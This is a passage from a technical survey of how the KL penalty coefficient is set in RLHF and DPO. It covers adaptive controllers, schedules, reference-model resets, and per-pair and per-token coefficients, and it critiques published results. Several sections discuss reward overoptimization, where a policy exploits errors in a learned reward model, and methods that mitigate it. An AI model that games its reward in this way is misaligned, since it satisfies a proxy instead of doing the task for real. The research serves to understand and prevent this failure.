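$$\min_{\beta\ge 0}\;\max_\pi\;\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref})-\kappa\big).$$

For a fixed β, κ only adds a constant, so the best policy is still the usual π*. β is now a Lagrange multiplier, and its correct value is where π* just meets the limit, or zero if the limit doesn't bind. At that value, β is the rate at which the achievable reward increases as the limit is loosened.

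The derivative of the expression with respect to β is κ − KL. Minimizing over β therefore means raising it when the KL is above the limit and lowering it when the KL is below:

$$\beta \leftarrow \max\big(0,\;\beta+\eta\,(\mathrm{KL}-\kappa)\big),$$

where η is a step size. Ziegler and colleagues' controller moves β in the same direction but changes it by a percentage instead of a fixed amount, so β stays positive and the rule needs no adjustment for the scale of the reward.

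*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the general version for RLHF with several rewards, some of which must satisfy a constraint, such as a minimum safety score. It explains that standard algorithms alternate between improving the policy and moving each multiplier in the direction of the constraint violation. The multipliers belong to the constrained rewards, and the KL coefficient stays fixed. But raising a reward's multiplier also weakens the KL penalty relative to that reward. With β = 0.1, increasing a safety reward's multiplier from 1 to 4 has the same effect on the balance between safety and KL as lowering β to 0.025.

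Constrained PPO, a method from 2023, applies the idea to reward overoptimization by limiting the reward instead of the KL. Dai and colleagues describe a version with one reward model. They first train PPO without a KL penalty and compare the proxy scores with a gold model's to find the proxy score at which further optimization stops helping. They then train a policy to stay as close as possible to the reference model while its proxy reward hits that score, θ:

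$$-\mathrm{KL}+\lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\theta\big)=\lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\tfrac1\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\Big)-\lambda\theta.$$

For positive λ, this is the usual objective with β = 1/λ. While the proxy reward is below θ, λ rises and β falls. Once the reward passes θ, λ falls and β rises, so the pull towards the reference model gets stronger relative to the reward.

A reward target may transfer better between training methods than a KL target, since PPO and best-of-n sampling looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores rather than against KL. But finding θ requires a gold standard, and θ may depend on the penalty. In their runs, a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL without raising the gold score. If that carries over, a penalized policy will reach a θ measured without a penalty before its gold reward peaks, which errs on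 the side of caution.

### When the penalty overwhelms the reward

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023) reported a run in which the controller seemed to do harm. They trained a 125-million-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using PPO with Ziegler and colleagues' controller and an initial β of 0.05. The reward rose at first but began to fall midway through training. According to the team, the policy had moved so far from the original model that the KL term dominated the reward. PPO without a KL penalty reached a higher reward, but its KL was also much higher.

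The way the controller updates β may explain how this can happen. Training starts at a KL of zero, so the controller cuts β by 2 percent per update until the KL reaches 80 percent of the target. Suppose that takes 50 updates, the target is 8 nats and β starts at 0.25, the right value for that target if rewards are normally distributed with s = 1. By then β has dropped to 0.09, for which the optimal KL is 60 nats, so the policy is likely to overshoot the target. Even if β then rises by the maximum 2 percent per update, it needs another 51 updates to get back to 0.25.

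While the KL stays above the target, β keeps growing, even if its current value would eventually bring the KL back down. In another of their experiments, Zhu and colleagues set the target to 6. If a policy's KL stayed at 30 nats for 100 updates with that target, β would rise from 0.05 to 0.36 and the average penalty from 1.5 to 10.9 points. The easiest way for the policy to improve its penalized reward would then be to move back towards the reference model, even if it lost most of what it had learned.

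This account of the run is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The comparison with and without the controller used only one seed, and Zhu and colleagues also saw instability without the controller. PPO was more stable with larger models, and at 6 billion parameters it controlled KL slightly better than their own method, which uses a fixed coefficient. Also, the reward that fell was the score from the reward model used in training. A working controller should cause some decline in that score when it pulls back a policy that has exceeded its KL limit, and the responses may even have improved.

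A developer could reduce the overshoot by keeping β constant until the KL first reaches the target, or by setting upper and lower bounds on β. Logging β alongside the KL and the reward would help distinguish a controller problem from a reward model problem.

### Schedules set in advance

A schedule changes β according to a plan, without measuring anything. *Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses one in GraphDPO, a variant of DPO that samples several responses from the current policy, ranks them by correctness and trains the policy to score each response above all strictly worse ones. GraphDPO adds a separate KL penalty, meant to stabilize early training, whose coefficient rises at first and then decays to zero by the end.

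The controller does nearly the opposite, loosening the penalty at the start and tightening it once the policy has moved. Either schedule can make sense. Early updates can be erratic, which favours a strong penalty at the start. Overoptimization comes later, when the policy produces text outside the reward model's training data, and a penalty that has vanished by then can't prevent it. The GraphDPO experiments used checked mathematics answers and program tests, where that risk is smaller. With a learned reward model, a decay to zero would leave the length of the run as the main safeguard.

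GraphDPO beat ordinary DPO on all three benchmarks, scoring 92.8 percent to DPO's 87.1 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But the experiments do not separate the effect of the schedule from that of the other changes. The schedule may have had little effect, because the printed penalty is the average of log π_θ − log π_ref over the sampled tokens. This is k1 in the loss, which has no effect on average if a program differentiates it directly. The main loss still contains the reference model, with its own fixed β, so the policy keeps some link to it after the KL term is gone.

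### Penalties that grow with the reward

The coefficient can also differ between responses in the same batch. *GuirlVG* (Kang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images as well as text, to find where to click in a screenshot. It used GRPO with rewards from 0 to 2, for following the answer format and for clicking inside the correct element. The method multiplies β by a response's reward divided by the maximum reward, so the coefficient falls from β for a perfect response to zero for one that earns no reward.

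They reason that high-reward responses are the most likely to cause overoptimization, but their KL need not be high if the original model already found them likely. A constant β may then fail to counterbalance the reward. Leaving aside GRPO's normalization, the rule turns a fixed charge into a percentage discount:

$$r-\frac{r}{m}\,\beta D = r\left(1-\frac{\beta D}{m}\right),$$

where m is the maximum reward and D the response's log-ratio. With β = 0.1 and D = 5, the discount is 25 percent. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 become 1.5, 0.75 and 0, while a constant penalty would make them 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5.

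Kang and colleagues measured accuracy on ScreenSpot, a benchmark of such clicking tasks, after 500 training steps.

| β | Penalty scaled by reward? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | no | 83.4% |
| 0.0001 | no | 85.6% |
| 0 | no | 84.7% |
| 0.0001 | yes | 87.4% |
| 0.000001 | yes | 77.5% |

Kang and colleagues credit the scaling with the gain from 85.6 to 87.4 percent, but the last row makes this doubtful. That run used a coefficient of one millionth, which the scaling made even smaller, so its result should have been almost the same as with no penalty. Yet it scored 7 points below the run with β = 0. They conclude that such a β is too small, but that cannot explain why zero did better. Variation between runs is a more likely explanation, and if it can produce a 7-point gap, it can easily produce one of 1.8 points.

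The size of the penalty supports the same conclusion. At β = 0.0001, a response with a log-ratio of 10 nats has a penalty of 0.001, while GRPO's normalized advantages are typically around 1. Scaling such a small penalty should barely affect training. A fair test would use a larger β and several seeds. It would also include a comparison with a constant coefficient chosen to give the same average penalty, because the scaling can only weaken the penalty at a given β.

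### Moving the reference model

All these methods measure the KL from a fixed reference model. The alternative is to replace the reference model with the current policy every so often, which resets the KL to zero.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) argues that the penalty should keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. At first, the reward model is accurate near the supervised fine-tuned model, whose responses the annotators compared. After every 100,000 training responses, the method retrains the reward model on the same preference pairs, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy is likely to write. The new reward model should be more accurate near the current policy, so that policy becomes the new reference for the penalty.

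To see which part helped, they trained Pythia 1B to summarize Reddit posts and used a larger reward model to judge the summaries against the human-written ones.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, with optimizer state and value network reset | 60.0% |
| PPO, with the reference model moved | 67.5% |
| full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Moving the reference while keeping the original reward model produced about two thirds of the full method's gain. Each row is a single run, and PPO's win rate had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across seeds in the main experiment. The 7.9-point gain is about twice the typical noise in the difference between two such runs, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

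The reweighting was also very mild. To limit noise, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power of 0.001, so a pair that the current policy is e⁵⁰ times as likely to produce as the original model counts only about 5 percent more. Most of the benefit may well have come from the moved reference.

Moving the reference weakens the overall pull towards the original model, so they also tried PPO with different values of β. Tuning β raised the gold score, but not to the level of the full method. Since the full method also retrains the reward model, this comparison cannot show whether resets alone beat a smaller coefficient.

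### Why dividing β is not enough

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tests resets alone. It uses the same summarization task, with GRPO and a new reference model every 200 steps in most experiments. The table gives win rates against human-written summaries, according to the gold reward model.

| Model | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, resets | DPO, fixed reference | DPO, resets |
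|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% | 45.9% | 45.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% | 68.0% | 66.6% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% | 48.5% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% | 71.6% | 73.4% |

Resets helped GRPO greatly in three of the four cases, and the 1B model with resets beat the 2.8B model without them. For the Pythia models, the team tuned β separately for each method, searching between 0.03 and 0.1 for a fixed reference and between 0.2 and 0.4 with resets. Resets need a larger coefficient because the KL starts again from zero after each one, which lets the policy move further.

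The team also tested whether a weaker penalty could replace resets. They kept the original reference and divided β by the round number (β, β/2, β/3 and so on). If the rounds converge, each has the same optimal policy as the matching round with resets. On Pythia 1B, this schedule clearly beat a fixed β but fell short of resets. The team attributes the shortfall to the fact that a reset explicitly holds the policy near the good region it found in the previous round, while a smaller β does not.

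The algebra supports this, because a policy's shortfall from the maximum is the coefficient times KL(π‖π*). In the fifth round with β = 0.3, a policy 1 nat away from π* loses 0.3 points with resets but only 0.06 with the schedule. The target is the same, but resets penalize deviations five times as strongly. A change that earns slightly more reward than it should, or that barely affects the reward, is therefore less likely to persist with resets.

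The paper also has a broader theory about why the policy ends a round in a good region. A reward model's mistakes are often sharp peaks, where a small change in the response greatly changes the score. If two nearly identical responses have nearly the same true reward but very different scores, the reward model must be wrong about at least one of them. Gradient descent tends to settle in flatter regions, particularly when training continues after the reward has stopped rising.

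Measurements on Pythia 1B fit this account. At the start of each round, the gradient and the reward rose quickly. After the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, small random changes to the network's weights lowered the reward less, and the reward model agreed better with the gold model on the policy's responses. Longer rounds generally gave a better trade-off between KL and gold reward, as expected if the benefit comes from the late part of a round. The formal proof covers continuous actions with normally distributed noise, not text, so for text these measurements are better evidence than the theorem.

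If flatness is what matters, penalizing large gradients directly should work without a KL penalty. The team tried this on AlpacaFarm, a set of chatbot instructions, with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge. For Qwen2.5 3B, the win rate was 59.2 percent with the gradient penalty, 52.8 percent with a KL penalty and 44.2 percent with neither. The gradient penalty also did best at 0.5B and 1.5B, by 1.6 points each time. However, it has its own coefficient, which the team had to tune for these experiments.

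Resets did no better than an ordinary KL penalty on AlpacaFarm. Win rates with resets and with the ordinary penalty were 17.4 and 16.9 percent at 0.5B, 27.1 and 27.6 percent at 1.5B, and 49.2 and 52.8 percent at 3B. These runs lasted at most 1,000 steps and were stopped early based on their win rate during training. If resets mainly help in long runs, early stopping would hide the benefit. Resets also made no consistent difference to DPO. The paper suggests that this is because DPO has no separate reward model whose sharp peaks a policy could exploit.

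### Does the penalty only stop training early?

The summarization results limit how far Gao and colleagues' early-stopping result generalizes. For Pythia 1B, policies trained with resets had higher gold scores than those trained with a fixed reference at the same KL from the original model, for every β tried. If a penalty could only affect when training stops, both groups would have the same gold score at a given KL.

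This is consistent with the original finding, which concerned a constant coefficient and a fixed reference model. In that setting, changing β may still do little more than move the stopping point. But the success of resets shows that a KL penalty can also influence which policy a run finds at a given distance. So a developer who still sees overoptimization after tuning a fixed β has reason to try resets before abandoning the penalty.

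It also counts against the simpler explanation that resets help only by keeping the KL term from growing until it dominates the reward. The researchers who first proposed resets for training reasoning models wanted to prevent this problem, which Zhu and colleagues also saw with PPO. A smaller or shrinking β would prevent it too, but neither worked as well as resets.

Training with resets still needs a stopping point. With normally distributed rewards of standard deviation 1 and β = 0.3, the optimal policy is 5.6 nats from the original model after one round and 139 nats after five. The penalty does not limit this total divergence, so the number of rounds is another setting to choose, and choosing it requires a gold standard such as human ratings.

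## Can DPO use a different beta for each batch or pair?

β enters the DPO loss separately for each preference pair, so nothing in the formula requires every pair to share one value. Several methods vary β by batch or by pair and report scores a few points above those of a fixed β. Results differ sharply between research groups, however, and the advantage nearly vanished in a comparison that tuned plain DPO's β separately for four models.

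### Similar pairs and easy pairs

β-DPO, the method of Wu and colleagues, rests on the finding that the best β depends on how much the two responses in a pair differ. They began with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, about 170,000 dialogues in which the two responses are usually close in quality. To make pairs with a larger gap, they kept each chosen response and replaced the rejected one with text from a fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, a weaker model. They then trained Pythia models on each dataset for one epoch, and GPT-4 compared the results with the chosen responses.

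Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the 1.4B model's win rate from 42 to 33 percent on the original pairs, but raising β improved the win rate on the pairs with a larger gap. Wu and colleagues think this happens because similar responses carry useful detail, which justifies a large update, while a model trained with a small β on obvious differences overfits to them.

The two datasets also differ in who wrote the responses. In the large-gap pairs, Pythia wrote every rejected response and none of the chosen ones, so a policy could tell chosen from rejected responses by style alone. The experiment therefore shows that the best β depends on the data, but not that the quality gap is the reason.

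A very negative preference margin, where the policy strongly favours the rejected response, may mean that the annotator mislabelled the pair. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, the filter that worked best removed the 20 percent of pairs with the largest gradients, which are the pairs with the lowest margins. A low margin alone therefore doesn't show whether a pair is informative or mislabelled.

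### One step of β-DPO

β-DPO scores each pair by M = β₀Δ, where β₀ is a base coefficient, usually 0.1, and Δ is the preference margin. It keeps running estimates of the average score, M₀, and of the standard deviation, s, and moves both a tenth of the way towards the current batch's values at each step. Next it draws 80 percent of the batch at random, giving each pair the weight exp(−(M − M₀)²/2s²), which favours typical scores. The pairs it keeps all get the same coefficient,

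$$\beta_{\rm batch} = \beta_0\,\big[1+\alpha\,(\bar M - M_0)\big],$$

where M̄ is their average score and α sets how strongly β responds. Performance usually peaked with α between 0.6 and 1.

This example uses a batch of five pairs, with α = 0.6 and running estimates M₀ = 0.5 and s = 1. The batch's scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.9, so M₀ rises to 0.55 and s to 1.09. The last column shows the β each pair would get if the rule applied to pairs instead of batches.

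| Margin Δ (nats) | Score M | Sampling weight | β for this pair alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −2 | 0.07 | −0.053 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.097 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.127 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.157 |
| 40 | 4 | 0.007 | 0.307 |

The filter keeps four pairs. About nine times in ten, it drops the pair with a margin of 40, which leaves an average margin of 0.25 and a β of 0.082. If it drops the pair with a margin of −20 instead, β is 0.172.

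Wu and colleagues found that using a different β for each pair worked badly. On a mixture with 40 percent large-gap pairs, the win rate was 29.2 percent with a fixed β, 34.9 percent with one β per batch and 16.8 percent with one per pair. They attribute the poor per-pair result to the extreme β values that outliers receive. The table suggests a more specific problem, that some β values are negative, which trains the model to prefer the rejected response. Rho (2025) points out in *Margin Adaptive DPO* that the batch rule can also produce a negative β, though a lower bound easily prevents this.

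The average score varies much less across real batches of 64 than in this example. If scores have a standard deviation of 1, the average of the 51 pairs kept varies by about 0.14, so β typically changes by less than 10%. A change that small would make no visible difference in most of the sweeps described earlier.

Even so, the reported gains are sizeable. The table gives win rates on the dialogue data.

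| Method | Pythia 410M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.2% | 42.8% | 51.5% |
| DPO with changing β, no filter | 27.2% | 43.5% | 55.2% |
| β-DPO | 30.2% | 48.7% | 57.1% |

With the filter and a fixed β, the 410M model reached 29.0 percent and the 2.8B model reached 53.4 percent. Most of the smallest model's improvement therefore came from discarding unusual pairs, not from changing β.

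### Testing a slightly different β

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduced ε-DPO, which sets β for each pair by estimating how a small change in β would affect that pair. It compares the preference logit, z = log π(y_w) − log π(y_l), at β/(1 + ε), β and β/(1 − ε), with ε = 0.01 in the main runs. The logit is high when the policy clearly favours the chosen response.

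Nobody can train a separate model for each coefficient at every step, so the method estimates what those models would do. At the optimum, the ratio π*/π_ref is proportional to e^(r/β), so dividing β by λ raises that ratio to the power λ. Lee and colleagues approximate this one token at a time by mixing the raw scores (logits) that the two networks give to each possible next token:

$$f_\lambda = \lambda f_\theta + (1-\lambda) f_{\rm ref}.$$

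The mixture slightly increases the changes made by training when λ = 1.01 and slightly reduces them when λ = 0.99. DPO already computes both sets of logits for its loss, so the test needs no extra pass through either model.

If z falls steadily as β rises, the pair gets the smaller coefficient, β/(1 + ε). If z rises steadily, the pair gets the larger one. Otherwise, it keeps the current β. After the update, the average coefficient over the batch becomes β for the next step.

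Differentiating z shows what the test responds to. At λ = 1,

$$\frac{dz}{d\lambda} = \Delta - (K_w - K_l),$$

where K_w and K_l add up the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model at each position of the chosen and rejected responses. For a small ε, the method lowers β when the margin exceeds K_w − K_l and raises it when the margin is smaller. Length matters too, because a longer response adds up KL over more tokens. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the test raised β despite a large positive margin. The chosen answer there was a full paragraph and the rejected one was two sentences.

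### Two methods that move β in opposite directions

Lee and colleagues found that pairs with small margins tend to get a larger β under ε-DPO, whereas β-DPO lowers β when margins are small. Either choice can count as "more aggressive". A smaller β lets a pair settle at a larger margin, while a larger β can strengthen the pair's push on the next update. That push is β·σ(−βΔ), where Δ is the margin, and it grows with β until βΔ reaches about 1.28, then shrinks. At β = 0.1, the turning point is a margin of 12.8 nats, and pairs below it gain influence when β is raised.

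As discussed earlier, AdamW cancels most of a change in β that applies to the whole batch, but it preserves the relative influence of pairs within a batch. A per-pair β therefore also weights each pair.

Lee and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models and trained on UltraFeedback prompts. They report length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and win rates on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark.

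| Method | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval | Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.8 | 16.3 | 40.3 | 32.6 |
| SimPO | 32.1 | 21.0 | 44.7 | 33.8 |
| ε-DPO | 35.6 | 17.2 | 46.4 | 36.7 |

The gain over DPO is large on AlpacaEval but only 0.9 points on Arena-Hard for Mistral, where SimPO did much better.

Differences between pairs probably don't explain these gains, because with ε = 0.01 the largest and smallest coefficients in a batch differ by only 2 percent. The shared β can change much more over a run. If 60 percent of pairs lower β and 40 percent raise it at each of 470 updates, roughly one pass over UltraFeedback, β ends at 41 percent of its starting value. Lee and colleagues also saw KL grow faster with a larger ε, which would fit a falling β. ε-DPO may therefore work mainly as an automatic schedule for one global coefficient.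 A comparison with ordinary DPO, using either the same schedule or a smaller fixed β, would test this.

### Is one β per batch too coarse?

Lee and colleagues object that β-DPO gives the same coefficient to every pair in a batch, although its argument is about individual pairs. They add that the result depends on the micro-batch size, which is the number of pairs a processor handles at once. The average score varies by 0.7 standard deviations when computed within micro-batches of two, compared with about 0.13 for a batch of 64. Two teams with the same settings but different hardware could therefore get different values of β.

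A program can remove the dependence on hardware by collecting the scores from all processors and micro-batches before it sets β, though this takes some extra coordination or computation. The complaint about coarseness is harder to answer, because β-DPO averages away most of the differences it was designed to respond to, and its per-pair version failed. Per-pair control could still work with a different rule, since the failed version allowed β to triple or turn negative, while ε-DPO limits each change to about 1 percent.

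Lee and colleagues also dispute that the margin measures a pair's quality. Among their examples of pairs whose logit falls as β rises, the one with the highest margin is a question about the singer Bessie Smith. The chosen answer consists of links and the rejected one tells her life story, so they consider the label close to an error. β-DPO would raise β for this pair, which they think gives a bad label more influence. By the formula above, a larger β would reduce the pair's influence at such a high margin, so the example is weaker evidence against β-DPO than they suggest.

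### Updating the reference model during DPO

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) introduces TR-DPO, which keeps β fixed and changes the reference model instead. One version replaces the reference with the current policy after a set number of steps, and the other blends some of the policy's weights into the reference at every step.

Replacing the reference model with the current model resets every preference margin to zero. Pairs that had almost stopped influencing training regain the weight they had at the start, and β limits only how far the model moves from the new reference. In the TR-DPO paper's own comparison, DPO made responses outside the dataset more likely, while TR-DPO made them less likely and made the chosen responses more likely.

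Llama 3 8B reportedly scored 40.3 on AlpacaEval with DPO, 42.8 with TR-DPO using replacement, and 43.5 with TR-DPO using blending. But when Lee and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B on the Anthropic data at four values of β, both versions of TR-DPO moved the model further from the original than DPO or ε-DPO did, and neither matched ε-DPO's win rate at the same KL. Resetting the reference model also made no consistent difference to DPO in the summarization experiments described earlier.

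### Aiming for a target KL

Chai (2026), in *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, adapts the feedback idea that Ziegler and colleagues used in RLHF. The program tracks a running average of the measured KL and updates a base coefficient:

$$\beta \leftarrow \beta\,\exp\!\Big(0.01\,\frac{\mathrm{KL}-\mathrm{KL}_{\rm target}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\rm target}}\Big).$$

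When the KL is twice the target, β rises by 1 percent per step. A faster rule then multiplies β by 1 + 4H, where H measures the model's uncertainty on the current batch. An H of 0.5 therefore triples β immediately.

The DPO loss has no KL term, so a larger β mostly slows further movement instead of pulling the policy back. Chai argues that a high β actually amplifies updates and causes drift. If so, the slower rule would be counterproductive, because it raises β when the KL is already too high.

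The experiment was very small. Chai trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 300 preference pairs for 120 steps, with four pairs per step and one random seed. The controller won 86 percent of comparisons with the best fixed β. It won about 91 percent of comparisons with β-DPO and ε-DPO when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, but only 64 percent when Gemini 2.0 Flash was the judge.

Two details make even the direction of these results uncertain. The best fixed value, 0.2, was the highest of the three that Chai tried, and the controller could exceed it whenever a batch looked uncertain, so the controller may have won just by using a larger β. The win rates are also hard to reconcile. The fixed β beat the untrained model in 92 percent of comparisons according to one judge and 84 percent according to the other, on 50 prompts, while the controller beat the same model in 87 percent, on 200 prompts. Two policies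 that do about equally well against the same opponent should be nearly even against each other, but the controller beat the fixed β 86 to 14.

### Tests by other teams

Independent tests of β-DPO have given conflicting results. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, ran it as a baseline on HelpSteer3, with a reward model as the judge. On 800 prompts, β-DPO won 24.5 percent of comparisons with plain DPO for a 1B Llama model and 8.7 percent for an 8B one. The 95 percent interval for the 8B model runs from 6.8 to 10.7 percent, so sampling noise can't explain the gap.

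The implementation may explain this result. Khorasani and colleagues' published update uses the raw margin Δ, whereas Wu and colleagues' formula uses β₀Δ. With β₀ = 0.05, this makes β respond 20 times as strongly, so Khorasani and colleagues' α of 0.2 corresponds to 4 in the original formula, twice the highest value that Wu and colleagues tried. An α of 0.2 was also the lowest of the three values in Khorasani and colleagues' search, which suggests that a weaker response would have done better. The 8B model's answers were more than twice as long as those from plain DPO, a common sign that β is too small. Khorasani and colleagues computed β over the whole batch, so the micro-batch problem was not the cause.

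β-DPO was the strongest baseline when Rho trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts. Rho chose the base β for every method from 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Rho's method, MADPO, beat plain DPO by 31 to 35 points (wins minus losses) but beat β-DPO by only 2 to 11, so β-DPO was probably well ahead of DPO.

MADPO first trains a reward model, then uses its scores to weight each pair's loss. The weights are meant to strengthen the signal from close pairs, but they also reduce the influence of suspicious labels. With an amplification factor of 4, a pair gets a weight of 1.34 if the reward model favours the chosen response by 1 point, but only 0.07 if it favours the rejected response by 1 point. The filter in β-DPO also removes many suspicious pairs, so handling label noise may explain more of both methods' success than adapting β does.

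Khorasani and colleagues' own method provides a cleaner test of varying β. For each prompt, it divides both β and a target lead by a learned number between 0.5 and 2. The target lead is based on how strongly annotators preferred the chosen response. In the length-normalized version for the 8B model, the policy with learned numbers won 57.7 percent of comparisons with an otherwise matched policy that used 1 for every prompt (95 percent interval, 54.3 to 61.0). This suggests some benefit from adapting to the prompt, though the result comes from one training seed and from the method's own developers.

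### What happens when plain DPO is tuned?

*SP^2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has the most relevant comparison. Before training, three language models rate how large and how certain the difference is between the two responses in each of 59,960 UltraFeedback pairs. The method multiplies the two ratings and converts the result to a β between 0.03 and 0.3, with larger values for clearer differences. The paper compares this method with plain DPO at the best of three β values, and with assigning each pair a random β. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores.

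| Model | Tuned DPO | Random β per pair | Combined ratings | Best rating setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 7.45 | 6.02 | 6.82 | 7.55 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 41.08 | 39.35 | 41.02 | 42.15 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.57 | not reported | not reported | 31.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.80 | 32.02 | 34.19 | 34.19 |

The method's default version, which combines all the ratings, never beat tuned DPO. The best setup for each model beat tuned DPO on two models and lost on two, by 1.3 points at most, even though the team picked it by its score on the same benchmark. The ratings contained useful information, since they beat random values on all three models for which both results are available. But they gave little benefit beyond a search over three fixed values of β. That search went no lower than 0.1, while other work on UltraFeedback found the best β between 0.01 and 0.04.

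Published scores for plain DPO can differ by more than the gain from an adaptive method. Wu and colleagues report that β-DPO raised Mistral 7B Instruct from 21.0 to 23.6 on AlpacaEval 2. In what should be the same setting, Lee and colleagues list 26.8 for plain DPO, taken from the SimPO project. Tuning may not fully explain the gap, since Wu and colleagues also got a lower score for SimPO than the original 32.1, at 28.5. For Llama 3 8B, the two DPO scores agree and β-DPO is about 3 points higher.

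ε-DPO has somewhat better evidence. In the Gemma experiment, Lee and colleagues gave DPO and ε-DPO the same four starting values of β, and ε-DPO's best win rate was higher. They used a single learning rate, however, which may suit one method better than the other. The joint grids described earlier showed that doubling the learning rate can matter more than quadrupling β.

None of these comparisons searches over both β and the learning rate for plain DPO and an adaptive method, with several seeds and the same number of runs for each. Adaptive methods also need a search. For their main results, Lee and colleagues searched over four learning rates and three values of ε, up to 12 runs per model. The same number of runs would cover plain DPO at four learning rates and three values of β, which is the sensible thing to try first.

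## Should every token get the same penalty?

A single β applies the same penalty per nat of KL divergence throughout the response, but the policy can still concentrate its changes on a few tokens. Several methods vary the penalty by token. One of them helped a small model learn longer addition problems and others raised chat scores, but their developers disagree about whether important tokens need a weaker or stronger penalty.

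### The KL divergence as a sum over tokens

A model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for each token given the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\rm ref}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big],$$

where the prefix s_t is the prompt plus all tokens before position t. Nothing in the sum limits a single term. A total of 10 nats over 200 tokens can mean 0.05 nats at every position, or 2 nats at five positions and none elsewhere. The penalty is 10β in both cases.

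The optimal policy is often closer to the second pattern. Let Z(s) be the average of e^(r/β) over all the ways the reference model might finish a response from prefix s. For a next token a, the optimum is

$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \pi_{\rm ref}(a\mid s)\,\frac{Z(s,a)}{Z(s)}.$$

When the choice of token doesn't affect the later reward, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's probabilities. Suppose a response opens with "Yes" or "No", "No" earns a reward of 1, and nothing else affects the reward. If the reference model opens with "No" 10 percent of the time, the optimal policy at β = 0.2 does so 94 percent of the time. The KL divergence is about 2 nats, all of it from the opening token.

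With a uniform β, a large change at one token is penalized only slightly because it adds little to the total KL. A developer wants this if the reward is right about that token, but if the reward is wrong, the penalty offers little protection. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) describes a related imbalance in reasoning models. It splits a response into long passages and single-token decisions about whether to stop or try again. A drift of 0.02 nats per token over a 100-token passage adds 2 nats, while raising the probability of trying again from 10 to 90 percent adds only 1.8.

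Standard PPO code already applies the penalty token by token, as Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024) describe in *DPO Meets PPO*. It uses the same β for every token, so the per-token penalties add up to the usual penalty on the whole response. Varying the penalty's strength across tokens means replacing β with a β_t that varies by position.

### A weaker penalty where the old model is unsure

Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, weight each token's penalty by how certain the reference model was at that point:

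$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[J(s)^n\,\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(a\mid s)}\right],\qquad J(s)=1-\frac{H(\pi_{\rm ref}(\cdot\mid s))}{H_{\max}}.$$

H is the entropy of the reference model's next-token distribution, and H_max is its largest possible value. The certainty J is 1 when the reference model puts all its probability on one token and 0 when it gives every token the same probability. The paper uses β for the exponent that we call n, and α for the KL coefficient, so its β of 150 does not mean a large KL penalty. A larger exponent weakens the penalty, as the table of weights J^n shows.

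| Certainty J | n = 10 | n = 150 | n = 500 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.951 | 0.368 |
| 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.861 | 0.606 | 0.00005 |
| 0.99 | 0.904 | 0.221 | 0.007 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.349 | 0.0000001 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers trained an 85-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch to add numbers of up to N digits, writing out every step. They then used reinforcement learning on longer numbers, with a reward of 1 for a correct result. Failures typically came from a few "critical tokens", such as the one where the model closed a list of digits too early instead of copying the extra digit. The reference model was less certain at these tokens than on the rest of the output, by 0.13 when N = 7.

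Before reinforcement learning, the seven-digit model added two eight-digit numbers correctly 49 percent of the time. When it was trained on eight-digit addition with a coefficient of 5 and an exponent of 150, the weighted penalty clearly beat the standard one. The probability of the correct critical token rose and stayed high under the weighted penalty, but often fell back to its starting level under the standard penalty.

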